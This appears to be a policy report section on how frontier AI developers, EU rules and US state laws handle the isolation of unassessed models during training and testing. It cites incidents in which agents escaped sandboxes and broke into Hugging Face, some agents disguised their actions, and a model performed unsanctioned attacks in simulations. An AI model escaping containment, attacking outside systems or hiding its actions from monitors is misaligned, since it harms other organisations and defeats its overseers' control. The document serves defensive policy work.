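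*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed using safety cases before deployment, so that developers could explain why a system is safe enough to develop, including to train and fine-tune. OpenAI added a procedure for doing this, which it was beginning to use internally. The details come from 卜's Chinese news report on the proposal, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

The documentation must cover how the company trains the model to behave well, isolates it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for weaknesses in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The chief scientist and the senior leaders responsible for research and safety review the result, and each can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have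 a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that invalidates the argument, such as a new security flaw.

Such a document could have improved Astra's protection before August 7. The training team would have had to write down how good at hacking Astra might become during the run, and why the isolation would hold against a model that good. Sol was already finding serious browser flaws, so the team would have struggled to argue that Sol's successor could not exploit them. A dissenting colleague could also have pointed out that agents had reached the internet in May, if the colleague knew about it. The people who led the response in July did not.

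The proposal only partly solves the problem, because the team still has to forecast an ability that nobody has measured. If the model improves faster than expected, the argument can become invalid during a run even if the sandbox has no new flaw. A team could reduce this risk by stating the greatest hacking ability its isolation can withstand, testing checkpoints against that limit, and pausing well before a model reaches it. The proposal also focuses on reinforcement learning runs, but the July intrusion began in an evaluation with reduced safeguards. Each such evaluation therefore needs a similar argument about its own tools and connections.

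Austin Long, who studies safety assurance at the University of York, raises a more basic difficulty in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). Long explains that engineers first draw a boundary around the system they want to show is safe, and that they will miss some risks if they draw it too narrowly. In July, a boundary around each agent's sandbox would have left out the shared service that the agents used to reach the internet and one another. Long doubts that established methods work at all for advanced AI without a better scientific understanding of it.

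The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters and researchers, published the sharpest criticism. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to continue, and companies could carry on as before with the reviewers' approval. Westover also objects that blocking only dangerous deployments comes too late and does not address theft. OpenAI's version acts earlier because it applies to training, but its reviewers all work for the company, so the concern about pressure remains.

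Westover adds that such a system could discourage companies from running hacking tests, because a test in which a model misbehaves would weaken the case for continuing. This would be serious, since developers need those tests to choose the right protection. The problem would be smaller if the case relied mainly on isolation rather than on the model's good behaviour. A reviewer can check whether a sandbox is connected to the internet, and the answer does not depend on how the model performed in its last test.

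Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Under OpenAI's proposal, its internal oversight bodies would have access to the documentation, and the company would publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents, but the public would learn about a weak safety case mainly after it had failed. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that practices for managing risk have fallen behind, especially now that risks emerge during development. AISI wants to work with developers on better practices that could later become formal standards, but it does not intend to impose them.

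## What law and official guidance require before an assessment

OpenAI adopted its safety documentation voluntarily and can weaken it again. Legal duties are harder to avoid, and several now apply to leading developers before they release a model. Companies can use a voluntary EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and three American states have passed their own laws. These rules mostly require companies to protect model weights and explain their own precautions, and none sets an isolation level for testing an unassessed model.

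California was the first state to act. Its law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law's main duties start in stages.

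| | Applies from | Duty before the model's own assessment | Internal use and testing | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | August 2, 2025 (AI Act rules); August 2, 2026 (enforcement) | Protect the weights throughout development | Covered, but a full assessment is due only before the model goes on the market | A minimum attacker to defend against; no isolation level |
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Follow the company's own published practices for securing unreleased weights | Extensive internal use covered; no specific rules for test environments | None |
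| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | As in California, and file a disclosure statement | As in California | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027 (disclosure statement); January 1, 2028 (framework and audits) | File a disclosure statement; from 2028, also as in California | As in California, with yearly audits from 2028 | None |

### The EU code's security goal

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models. A developer can sign the code or show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission can demand access to a model or order a recall, under enforcement powers that began a year after the rules themselves, according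 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Companies that sign the code must secure a model "along the entire model lifecycle", so the duty applies before the model is tested. Each company sets a security goal, which names the attackers it will defend against and must take into account the "current and expected capabilities" of its models. Because expected capabilities count, a company can't justify weak security on the grounds that nobody has tested the model yet. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. In July 2026, a company in OpenAI's position, with one model already at High, would have had to consider that the next might be Critical.

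The security goal must cover insiders and, at a minimum, an outside group comparable to ten experienced security professionals. The group has several months, up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop roughly this kind of criminal group. The company itself forecasts which other attackers to expect, which could include states, and must add them to the goal.

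The code also lists measures for unreleased weights: a register of every device and location that stores them, alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, and encryption in storage and in transit. The company may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. A complete register could have helped OpenAI in July, when it overlooked one checkpoint of its research model.

The code's definition of insider threats includes AI models, so a company must also guard against a model that tries to copy its own weights or sabotage training. One listed measure is to sandbox models, but its stated purpose is to stop them from copying themselves out. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to copy their weights. A sandbox could therefore meet the code's stated purpose and still let a model attack other organisations. The code's general duty to keep risks acceptable covers such attacks,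 but the company decides what isolation this requires.

Companies may phase in the required security measures as a model becomes more capable. This is reasonable for an early checkpoint with little ability to write coherent text. For a later checkpoint, however, the company has to estimate the model's ability before it knows which measures are due, and testing was supposed to provide that estimate.

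The code's rules on evaluations also don't specify how much security is required. Test teams should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the company must take "appropriate security measures for the evaluations". Outside evaluators need appropriate information security too. The code lists at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, so a model may be tested with reduced safeguards for about a month under whatever protection the company considers appropriate.

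### Lighter rules for similar models

Under the EU code, a company must finish a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. Until then, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it has set in advance, for example after a certain amount of training compute or when the model gets new users or tools. The first connection to the internet would be a sensible trigger point, but the code leaves that choice to the company. The lighter tests don't have to meet the code's standards for elicitation. A model that stays in-house, like OpenAI's research model, might never have to undergo a full assessment.

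The code reduces the work further for models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each kind of risk, the company has to show that the new model:

- raises no materially different risk scenario
- scores no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences
- has no known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk much

The company then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip some of its regular reports to the EU's AI Office.

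This saves effort on minor variants of a model, but it relies on quick benchmarks, which are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The code is also lenient about which models can serve as the reference. The company can use a model that completed the full assessment, or one that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, as long as the company knows that earlier model well and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

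American biosafety rules keep close relatives of a BSL-4 microbe at BSL-4 by default. The EU code does not automatically require the same protection for a dangerous model's successor, though a company would find it hard to argue that it expected the successor to be weaker.

A developer must protect a model's weights even if the model is similar to a safe one. A separate exemption removes this duty for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little from such a model. But the exemption also removes the duty to use sandboxes, and a model that is not worth stealing may still be able to attack other people's computers. A developer should also have to compare the two models before relying on the exemption, so it offers little relief at the start of testing.

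### Company frameworks as law in three states

The state laws leave more to the companies. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk practices and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later rules, because acting too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

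*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for its most capable models. The framework must describe the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. It must also explain how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Finally, it must address the risk from internal use, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

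SB 53 gives legal force to whatever a company promises in its published framework. A company that promises two independent layers of isolation breaks the law if it uses only one, but it would face much less legal risk if it had promised only "appropriate" isolation. The law therefore rewards vague wording, although publication helps somewhat because outsiders can compare frameworks and criticise the weak ones.

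The law also doesn't define "extensive internal use". Only a few OpenAI staff used the research model in July, but hundreds of agents ran it. A regulator could reasonably call this extensive, but the company could answer that running a test is not the kind of use the law was meant to cover.

Giving a model to an outside evaluator does not count as deployment under SB 53. If it did, a developer would have to publish a report on the model before or at the start of every outside test, which would discourage such tests. But the law sets no conditions for the evaluator's environment. The developer's framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk, but it doesn't have to cover how they isolate the model.

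A model falls under SB 53 if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer can calculate this figure before it knows anything about the model's abilities, but the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model may cross the threshold late in training. For example, if a company uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations for initial training and then 0.4 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning, the model crosses the threshold halfway through the reinforcement learning. The company counts as a frontier developer from the start because it "intends to use" that much computing power. But the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with it, so the company could argue that its framework need not cover earlier checkpoints, even though the model may already be using tools on real computers before it crosses the threshold. A very capable model that needs less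 computing power would fall outside the law.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. Companies may be more candid as a result, but outside experts can't check their reasoning. The summaries will also often arrive late. Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely six weeks before announcing it, so a quarterly summary could easily have come after the announcement.

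The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now largely follows California's law. An amendment brought the two laws closer and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York requires somewhat more explanation because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. The internal-use summaries are due every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

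New York also forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is one of the few duties that clearly apply before anyone has assessed a model. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, but it need not describe how the company isolates its tests. A company that fails to follow its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These are small sums for a leading developer. By the estimates Forlini cited, OpenAI may have spent several times the first fine on computing power to investigate the July intrusion.

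Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a similar disclosure statement from January 1, 2027. The duty to publish and follow a framework starts a year later. The act sets no separate start date for incident reports and internal-use summaries, so those duties presumably begin when it takes effect. During 2027, a company may therefore have to summarise its internal risk assessments for Illinois before the state requires it to have a framework for making them.

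Illinois's most important addition is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, must have access to all reasonably necessary material, and reports whether the company has "substantially complied". The company then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor could discover that a company had promised to check its sandboxes before each test but hadn't. But the auditor compares the company's practice with the act and the company's own framework, and has no official isolation level to measure it against. A yearly audit will also come too late for most models, since developers release new ones every few months.

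Employees could report a problem before the audit finds it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large developers in Illinois must maintain an anonymous internal reporting process and give the employee who made a report monthly updates. This process may improve security for an unassessed model more than the audit does, because staff are often the only people who know that a risky test is under way.

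### Which test incidents a developer must report

The states have short deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident, but they define such incidents narrowly. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

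Under all three laws, the theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and a loss of control is reportable only if it has caused death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk is also reportable, but such a risk generally means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A thief could therefore copy the weights of an unassessed model without triggering a report in any of these states, although such a theft may be the most serious security failure a developer can have.

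A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring can also count, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Hugging Face intrusion might qualify because some agents tried to disguise what they were doing, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. The company could argue, however, that these clumsy attempts did not increase the risk of a catastrophe. The incidents at Irregular probably would not qualify, because the models could use an open internet connection without deceiving Anthropic.

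The EU code fits these cases better. A company that signs it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. The code explicitly includes cyberattacks and the copying of weights by a model or a thief, even if no one was hurt. Companies should also take near misses into account when they reassess a model.

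All these deadlines depend on someone noticing the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident at Irregular, and a 72-hour deadline would not have started until then. The EU code requires companies to install tools that detect suspicious activity on all their networks and devices, which should help them notice incidents in their own test environments. None of the state laws specifically requires a developer to monitor its tests. Singer and colleagues recommend that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and the cases from 2026 suggest this would require a broader definition.

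### Guidance for testers

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on November 12, 2026, deals much more directly with isolation. It concentrates on higher-risk tests of hacking ability, in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which testers have reduced or disabled its safeguards. Testers know these conditions before the test starts, so they can apply the guidance to an unassessed model without guessing how capable it is. Biosafety rules similarly require stronger containment for growing a virus than for examining a swab.

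The agency warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards, and AISI's experiment with Mythos 5 supports this warning. The agency recommends that testers:

- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access
- limit those permissions and use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly
- rehearse emergency shutdowns and make sure that operators can isolate systems or stop a test
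- fix weaknesses and apply the lessons of earlier incidents to later tests

The advice on shutdowns looks especially useful given that OpenAI was slow to end a run after an alert in September. A rehearsal might have revealed this delay before a real agent reached an outside system.

The guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests, which is appropriate because they can refuse to start one. It covers only hacking tests and the use of AI in cyber defence, and it excludes production environments. A company whose staff start using a new model on ordinary internal systems would probably need other advice.

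AISI published its statement on best practice a month earlier, on October 12. The statement covers frontier development more widely, including the practices that developers most urgently need while they are still building a model. AISI had recently corrected its own practice, announcing a rebuilt test environment less than two weeks before the statement.

Neither document is binding, but both could gain some legal weight indirectly. The state laws require a company's framework to describe how it incorporates national standards and agreed industry practices, and the company must then follow that framework. Companies that sign the EU code recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. If most leading developers adopt automatic shutdowns or two layers of network isolation, a company without them will find it harder to justify its security to a regulator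 or auditor.

### Proposals that would reach training

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that failed.

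Anthropic's accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also require developers to publish regular risk reports, have an independent evaluator review them, and secure their "whole development environment", which would cover training infrastructure as well as the weights. According to Quartz (2026), fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. State laws would remain in place unless Congress passed a law at least as strict.

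A test before release would not have covered OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to release. Amodei's November outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes broader measures, none of which is law. Besides mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, it would put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. For that kind of internal use, the wait would replace a check like Anthropic's 24-hour review with one long enough to include weeks of realistic work.

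Evaluators inside a company could examine a sandbox before the first test and see warning signs that might otherwise stay within one team. At OpenAI, an evaluator with access to all the teams might have connected the signs that different groups noticed in May and June. The power to block training would be harder to use well, because officials would have to decide whether a run was too risky before the model existed, based on the planned computing power, the previous model's abilities and the quality of the isolation.

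Assessors would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about another proposed framework, which would require an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, before release. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's capacity to keep up. Because there are only about five leading laboratories, the institute thinks the government could run such assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The deadline also sets the wrong default, because it would let a developer release a model before its evaluation was finished. The plan for samples from Mars instead keeps material in containment if a test is inconclusive.

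The main political objection is that such rules favour incumbents. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Ojha had raised a similar concern about the June proposal in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, arguing that large laboratories can afford lawyers, auditors and former regulators, while smaller ones struggle with the cost. Anthropic would be among the companies best able to pay, so its support for the rules is not purely a sacrifice.

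The size of this advantage depends on how the costs are divided. If evaluators and audits cost every covered company $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it on them, and one with $20 billion would spend 0.1%. A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws exempts the smallest companies, and the government could also scale the fees or pay the evaluators itself. Exempting a small company from isolating a dangerous model would be much harder to justify, because a model that breaks into other people's systems does the same damage whatever its developer's revenue.

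## How strict the default isolation should be

The laws and guidance leave each developer to decide how strictly to isolate an unassessed model. A developer could use the isolation level that its previous model needed, one level above that, or the strictest level it has. It can apply any of these rules before the first test, because they depend only on what it knows about its earlier models and its own systems.

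### Three default rules

| Default rule | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The previous model's level | The new model is about as capable as the last one and behaves about as well | Any large jump between models |
| One level above the previous model's | The jump is no larger than one level | A larger jump |
| The strictest level available | The developer's best isolation is good enough | A model that can defeat anything the developer has built |

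In July 2026, AISI and OpenAI both used something close to the previous-model rule. AISI kept the open internet connection it had judged acceptable for weaker models, and OpenAI restarted its cyber tests behind the same kind of barrier as before.

OpenAI had earlier come closer to the one-level-above rule. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), it said it planned to treat each new model as potentially High, a level above its models at the time. But that level was fixed, so it did not rise when OpenAI released its first High models in February. If OpenAI had always planned for one level above its latest model, it would have started preparing for Critical then, six months before it tested Astra.

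The strictness of the one-level-above rule also depends on how wide the levels are. OpenAI has only two cyber thresholds, so one level above High is the top. With narrower levels, a single model could jump two levels.

The strictest level a developer has may still be too weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a framework that reserves its strongest security for models with critical-risk scores and states that this security needs further work and investment. The problem is worst for weight security, because the buildings and hardware needed for RAND's highest security level take years to prepare. Cutting a sandbox off from the internet is much quicker. OpenAI blocked outbound connections within about a day of its July 19 alert. A developer can therefore adopt the strictest available isolation for its tests long before it can adopt the strictest security for its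 weights.

### How far one model can jump

The previous-model rule is reasonable only if no model is much better at hacking than the one before it, and several measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some models are.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises | GPT-5, August 2025: 27% | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025: 76% |
| AISI's simulated 32-step attack | All models before Mythos Preview: never completed | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts |
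| The same attack | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber, easy tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 14% | GPT-6 Astra: 63% |
| Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test network | GPT-5.6 Sol: never completed | GPT-6 Astra: every completed run |

A rival can also catch up within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview itself improved between checkpoints, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, so a developer may need to reconsider the isolation level even without a new model.

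The 32-step attack took place on a small, weakly defended network, so AISI built a series of harder ones with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI released Sol and Astra about two months apart. Sol failed every attempt on this network, while Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and its successor in all 12.

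Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that these tests had no active defenders and that a setup error gave the models a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a smaller change in other tests, where success rose from 15% to 30% on medium tasks and from 17% to 39% on hard tasks, and neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. The size of the jump depends on the test, but the largest jump matters more than the average because a sandbox has to withstand whatever the model does best.

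Experts find such jumps hard to predict. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain unsolved for some time. A developer choosing an isolation level has to make a similar forecast, usually with less time and evidence.

None of these scores directly measures whether a model can escape from a particular sandbox. A sandbox that held a model scoring 27% may also hold one scoring 76%, but the earlier model's failure to escape is poor evidence of this, because it was a less demanding test of the sandbox.

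### When strict isolation is worth its cost

Whether strict isolation is worth its cost depends on how likely the model is to exceed the assumed level and how much damage would follow. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a 10% chance of exceeding that level, that a serious breach would follow in 5% of those cases, and that such a breach would cause a $500 million loss. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.05 × $500 million, or $2.5 million.

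If strict isolation removes this risk and costs $1 million, it is worth buying. It would pay for itself whenever the chance of exceeding the assumed level is above 4%, since 0.04 × 0.05 × $500 million is $1 million. If it costs $10 million, the chance would have to be above 40%.

Under the previous-model rule, it is hard to argue that the chance is below 4%, and it could well be above 40%. However, the measured jumps are a biased sample because people report large jumps more often than small ones.

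The same method can compare all three rules. The table uses the same 5% chance of a breach and $500 million loss, and is based on the assumption that even the strictest isolation leaves some risk.

| Default rule | Chance that the model exceeds it | Expected loss | Extra cost of isolation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The previous model's level | 50% | $12.5 million | None | $12.5 million |
| One level above | 10% | $2.5 million | $1 million | $3.5 million |
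| The strictest level available | 1% | $0.25 million | $10 million | $10.25 million |

With these numbers, going one level above is cheapest. The strictest level would be cheaper if a breach cost more than $2 billion, or if the developer could cut the extra cost of strict isolation to below about $3.25 million. The previous-model rule is the most expensive, even though it adds nothing to the developer's budget.

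A developer might still choose weaker isolation, because it pays for the isolation while much of the loss may fall on others, as it did on Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. Liability would give a company a financial reason to consider the whole loss, including the part that falls on others, when it chooses the isolation level.

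Some parts of strict isolation add very little overhead. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on a service that runs sandboxes for reinforcement learning, reports that adding controls on incoming and outgoing traffic raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. The extra 1.5 seconds is about 0.02% of the running time of a two-hour hacking task. Most of the burden of strict isolation comes from rebuilding test environments, monitoring them and delaying other work.

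### The effect of many runs

Even a small chance of an incident per run can add up when a developer repeats a test thousands of times. Anthropic's first review found six runs out of 141,006 in which a model entered real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. If each run independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one incident would be about 35% over 10,000 runs and 99% over 100,000. Keeping the chance below 1% over 10,000 runs would require a rate of about one in a million.

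The real runs were not independent. Four of the six came from the same test, and all six depended on machines that Anthropic and Irregular wrongly believed were offline. Closing the connection would have prevented every incident, however many runs there were. While it was open, the risk varied greatly between tests. Siddik cautions in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account establishes how often such incidents recur.

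*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that in OpenAI's July runs, the isolation failed first between the sandboxes, through an environment they shared. Once one agent had found a way out, others could use it, so the risk in each run depended on what had happened in the rest.

A clean record can be misleading when affected runs cluster. Suppose an average of 1 in 23,500 runs is still affected, but always in groups of four. The chance of any incident in 10,000 runs falls from 35% to about 10%, but each incident affects four runs instead of one. The developer would see longer periods without incidents and could easily mistake them for evidence of good isolation.

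### What strict isolation costs

Strict isolation makes a test safer, but it can make a model look weaker than it is. Human attackers look things up and download tools, which is why AISI allowed internet access in its July tests. A model without these resources may fail a task it could complete in the real world. If that result leads the developer to release it with light safeguards, the isolation will have made the release more dangerous.

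Open internet access can distort results in the other direction. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to write software, cites an audit in which the coding company Cursor found that 63% of one leading model's successes on a programming benchmark came from retrieving the published fix instead of working it out. Across the audit, 57% of the cheating used a fix found on the public web, and 9% used one found in the project history bundled with the task. Blocking internet access prevents only the first kind, so Cursor also removed the project history until scoring.

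The system in *Arctic-SWE* blocks direct outbound traffic by default but lets agents install software through a controlled service. This removes one of the main disadvantages of working offline. However, the service needs strong protection, because OpenAI's agents escaped through one with a similar purpose. A developer could avoid this weakness by storing approved software inside the isolated network, with no connection to outside networks.

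Another option is to simulate the outside world. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which language models simulated every system that Astra interacted with, so its actions affected no real systems. Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5, but it had never attacked the surrounding infrastructure in OpenAI's simulated tests. Simulations let testers study dangerous behaviour safely, but this disagreement suggests that the results depend heavily on the scenario. The results are even harder to interpret when models recognise that they are in a simulation.

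Delays also affect safety research. Even the safety work on Astra that OpenAI prioritised in August had to wait for suitable environments. If researchers can't run a new model, they can't find its faults or improve its monitors. A long enough delay could leave a developer less prepared for its next model.

Withholding access also means giving up more as models become more useful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine and makes its developers more productive. Anthropic argues that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but acknowledges that the possible damage keeps growing. This argument is reasonable for a model whose behaviour the company has studied, but much weaker for an unassessed model, because the evidence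 that failures have become less likely comes from earlier models.

Small developers may be unable to comply with a strict default. A company with twenty engineers can block internet access, but it would struggle to staff a security team around the clock or build separate computing clusters. A universal rule could drive such companies out of the field, or lead them to claim they follow it when they don't.

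### Adding access in steps

A developer can avoid many of these drawbacks by starting with strict isolation and loosening it as evidence comes in. For example, it could begin with a sandbox that connects only to the service running the model. It could then allow access to a store of approved software, then a few internal tools, then a short list of websites. Tests that need only the first stage can start immediately, without waiting for the later stages.

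Adding tools and connections one at a time also shows how much isolation affects the results. If a model's score rises sharply when it gets the approved software, the earlier score understated its ability. If the score barely changes, there is less reason to take the greater risk of opening an internet connection. If testers added several things at once, they couldn't tell how much each one affected the score, and they would find it harder to work out which permission had allowed any dangerous behavior.

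Permissions that each pose a limited risk may be dangerous together. For example, a model that can both read private files and send messages may leak the files. Testers therefore have to assess each new permission in combination with those the model already has.

They also need to limit what the model may do with each connection. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives the example of an agent whose permissions specified which booking service it could use but not whose reservations it could act on. Sandboxing determined what the agent could reach, but CoSAI argues that agents also need explicit limits on what they are authorized to do there.

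### Exempting models well behind the frontier

Cheap benchmarks could spare small developers much of this work. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is an example draft for companies whose models are substantially behind the leading ones. It lets a developer skip the more demanding measures as long as its models meet all of these conditions:

- They score below set limits on every listed test of general ability, such as mathematics and programming.
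- They score well below both human experts and leading models on quick tests of dangerous abilities.
- The developer has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

METR left the limits blank for each developer to fill in, but recommended setting them conservatively because simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to dangerous abilities. For example, on one test in the draft, about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%, so a cautious limit would be well below 57.4%. A low limit avoids much of the risk that weak test results hide a dangerous ability, because a model that is far behind on everything would need an enormous hidden advantage in one area to be dangerous.

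Under the draft, a developer must do a full assessment once a model exceeds any limit. It must repeat the assessment when effective compute has grown fourfold since the last assessed model, and at least every six months, because better tools can improve a model without further training. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities, it must stop further frontier development until it can.

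The draft compares models with the scores of frontier models from early 2024. Many small developers probably have models that exceed those scores by now, so the exemption would help few of them. Updating the reference scores to the current frontier would exempt more models, but those models would be just as able to break out of a sandbox as before. For isolation, the limit should be an absolute level of hacking ability that the developer's basic sandbox can withstand. This limit could rise if sandboxes improve.

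The draft mainly links a model's abilities to the security its weights need and the conditions for deploying it, so it doesn't settle how to isolate the tests themselves. Even an exempt developer should block internet access by default when its model can run code, because this is cheap and doesn't require a large security team. The exemption could then cover the more expensive measures, such as separate clusters and constant staffing.

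### Whether sandboxing can be enough

All three default rules assume that a developer can build a sandbox strong enough to contain the model. Since the July incidents, people have disagreed about whether this is possible.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe two camps. Many cybersecurity practitioners think the companies neglected basic precautions, so they don't see the incidents as a sign that AI has reached a new level. Many AI safety researchers see the incidents mainly as a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to conceal their reasoning. *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* (O'Brien, 2026) is close to the first camp and attributes the breakouts to flaws in the evaluations, not to rogue models.

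In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer, mostly tries to assess other people's arguments on the question. Green describes several failures at OpenAI that ordinary security practice should have prevented. These include the neglected warning in May and OpenAI's failure to fix another flaw, which had been public for weeks, when it rebuilt the compromised service in July.

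The neglected warnings and repairs support the security practitioners' view, since better work would have removed those weaknesses. Green also mentions the agent that reached an outside chatbot in September. That incident is more troubling, because OpenAI was by then paying close attention to isolation and still missed a route out.

The best reason for optimism is that an agent can act only through the systems it can reach. GitLab (2026) cites OpenAI's observation that permissions and available connections still limit what an agent can do, and concludes that existing controls still work if companies are more careful about what agents can reach. GitLab sells tools for software developers, so it has some interest in this conclusion, but the argument, though limited, is sound because a model cannot attack a company over a network that has no path to that company.

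Others doubt that developers can block every path. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, argues that the central difficulty is that advanced AIs might use strategies humans could not have thought of. Blocking all traffic by default closes routes that nobody has imagined, but the barrier itself may have flaws that only the model can find.

According to LobsterBlog's *The Bottle Was the Fiction* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in August that containing AI is impossible and that models anyone can download already match the leading ones. A month later, Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quoted a narrower finding. The security firm Trail of Bits had concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine (software that imitates a separate computer) is not enough to contain a modern agent with hacking skills.

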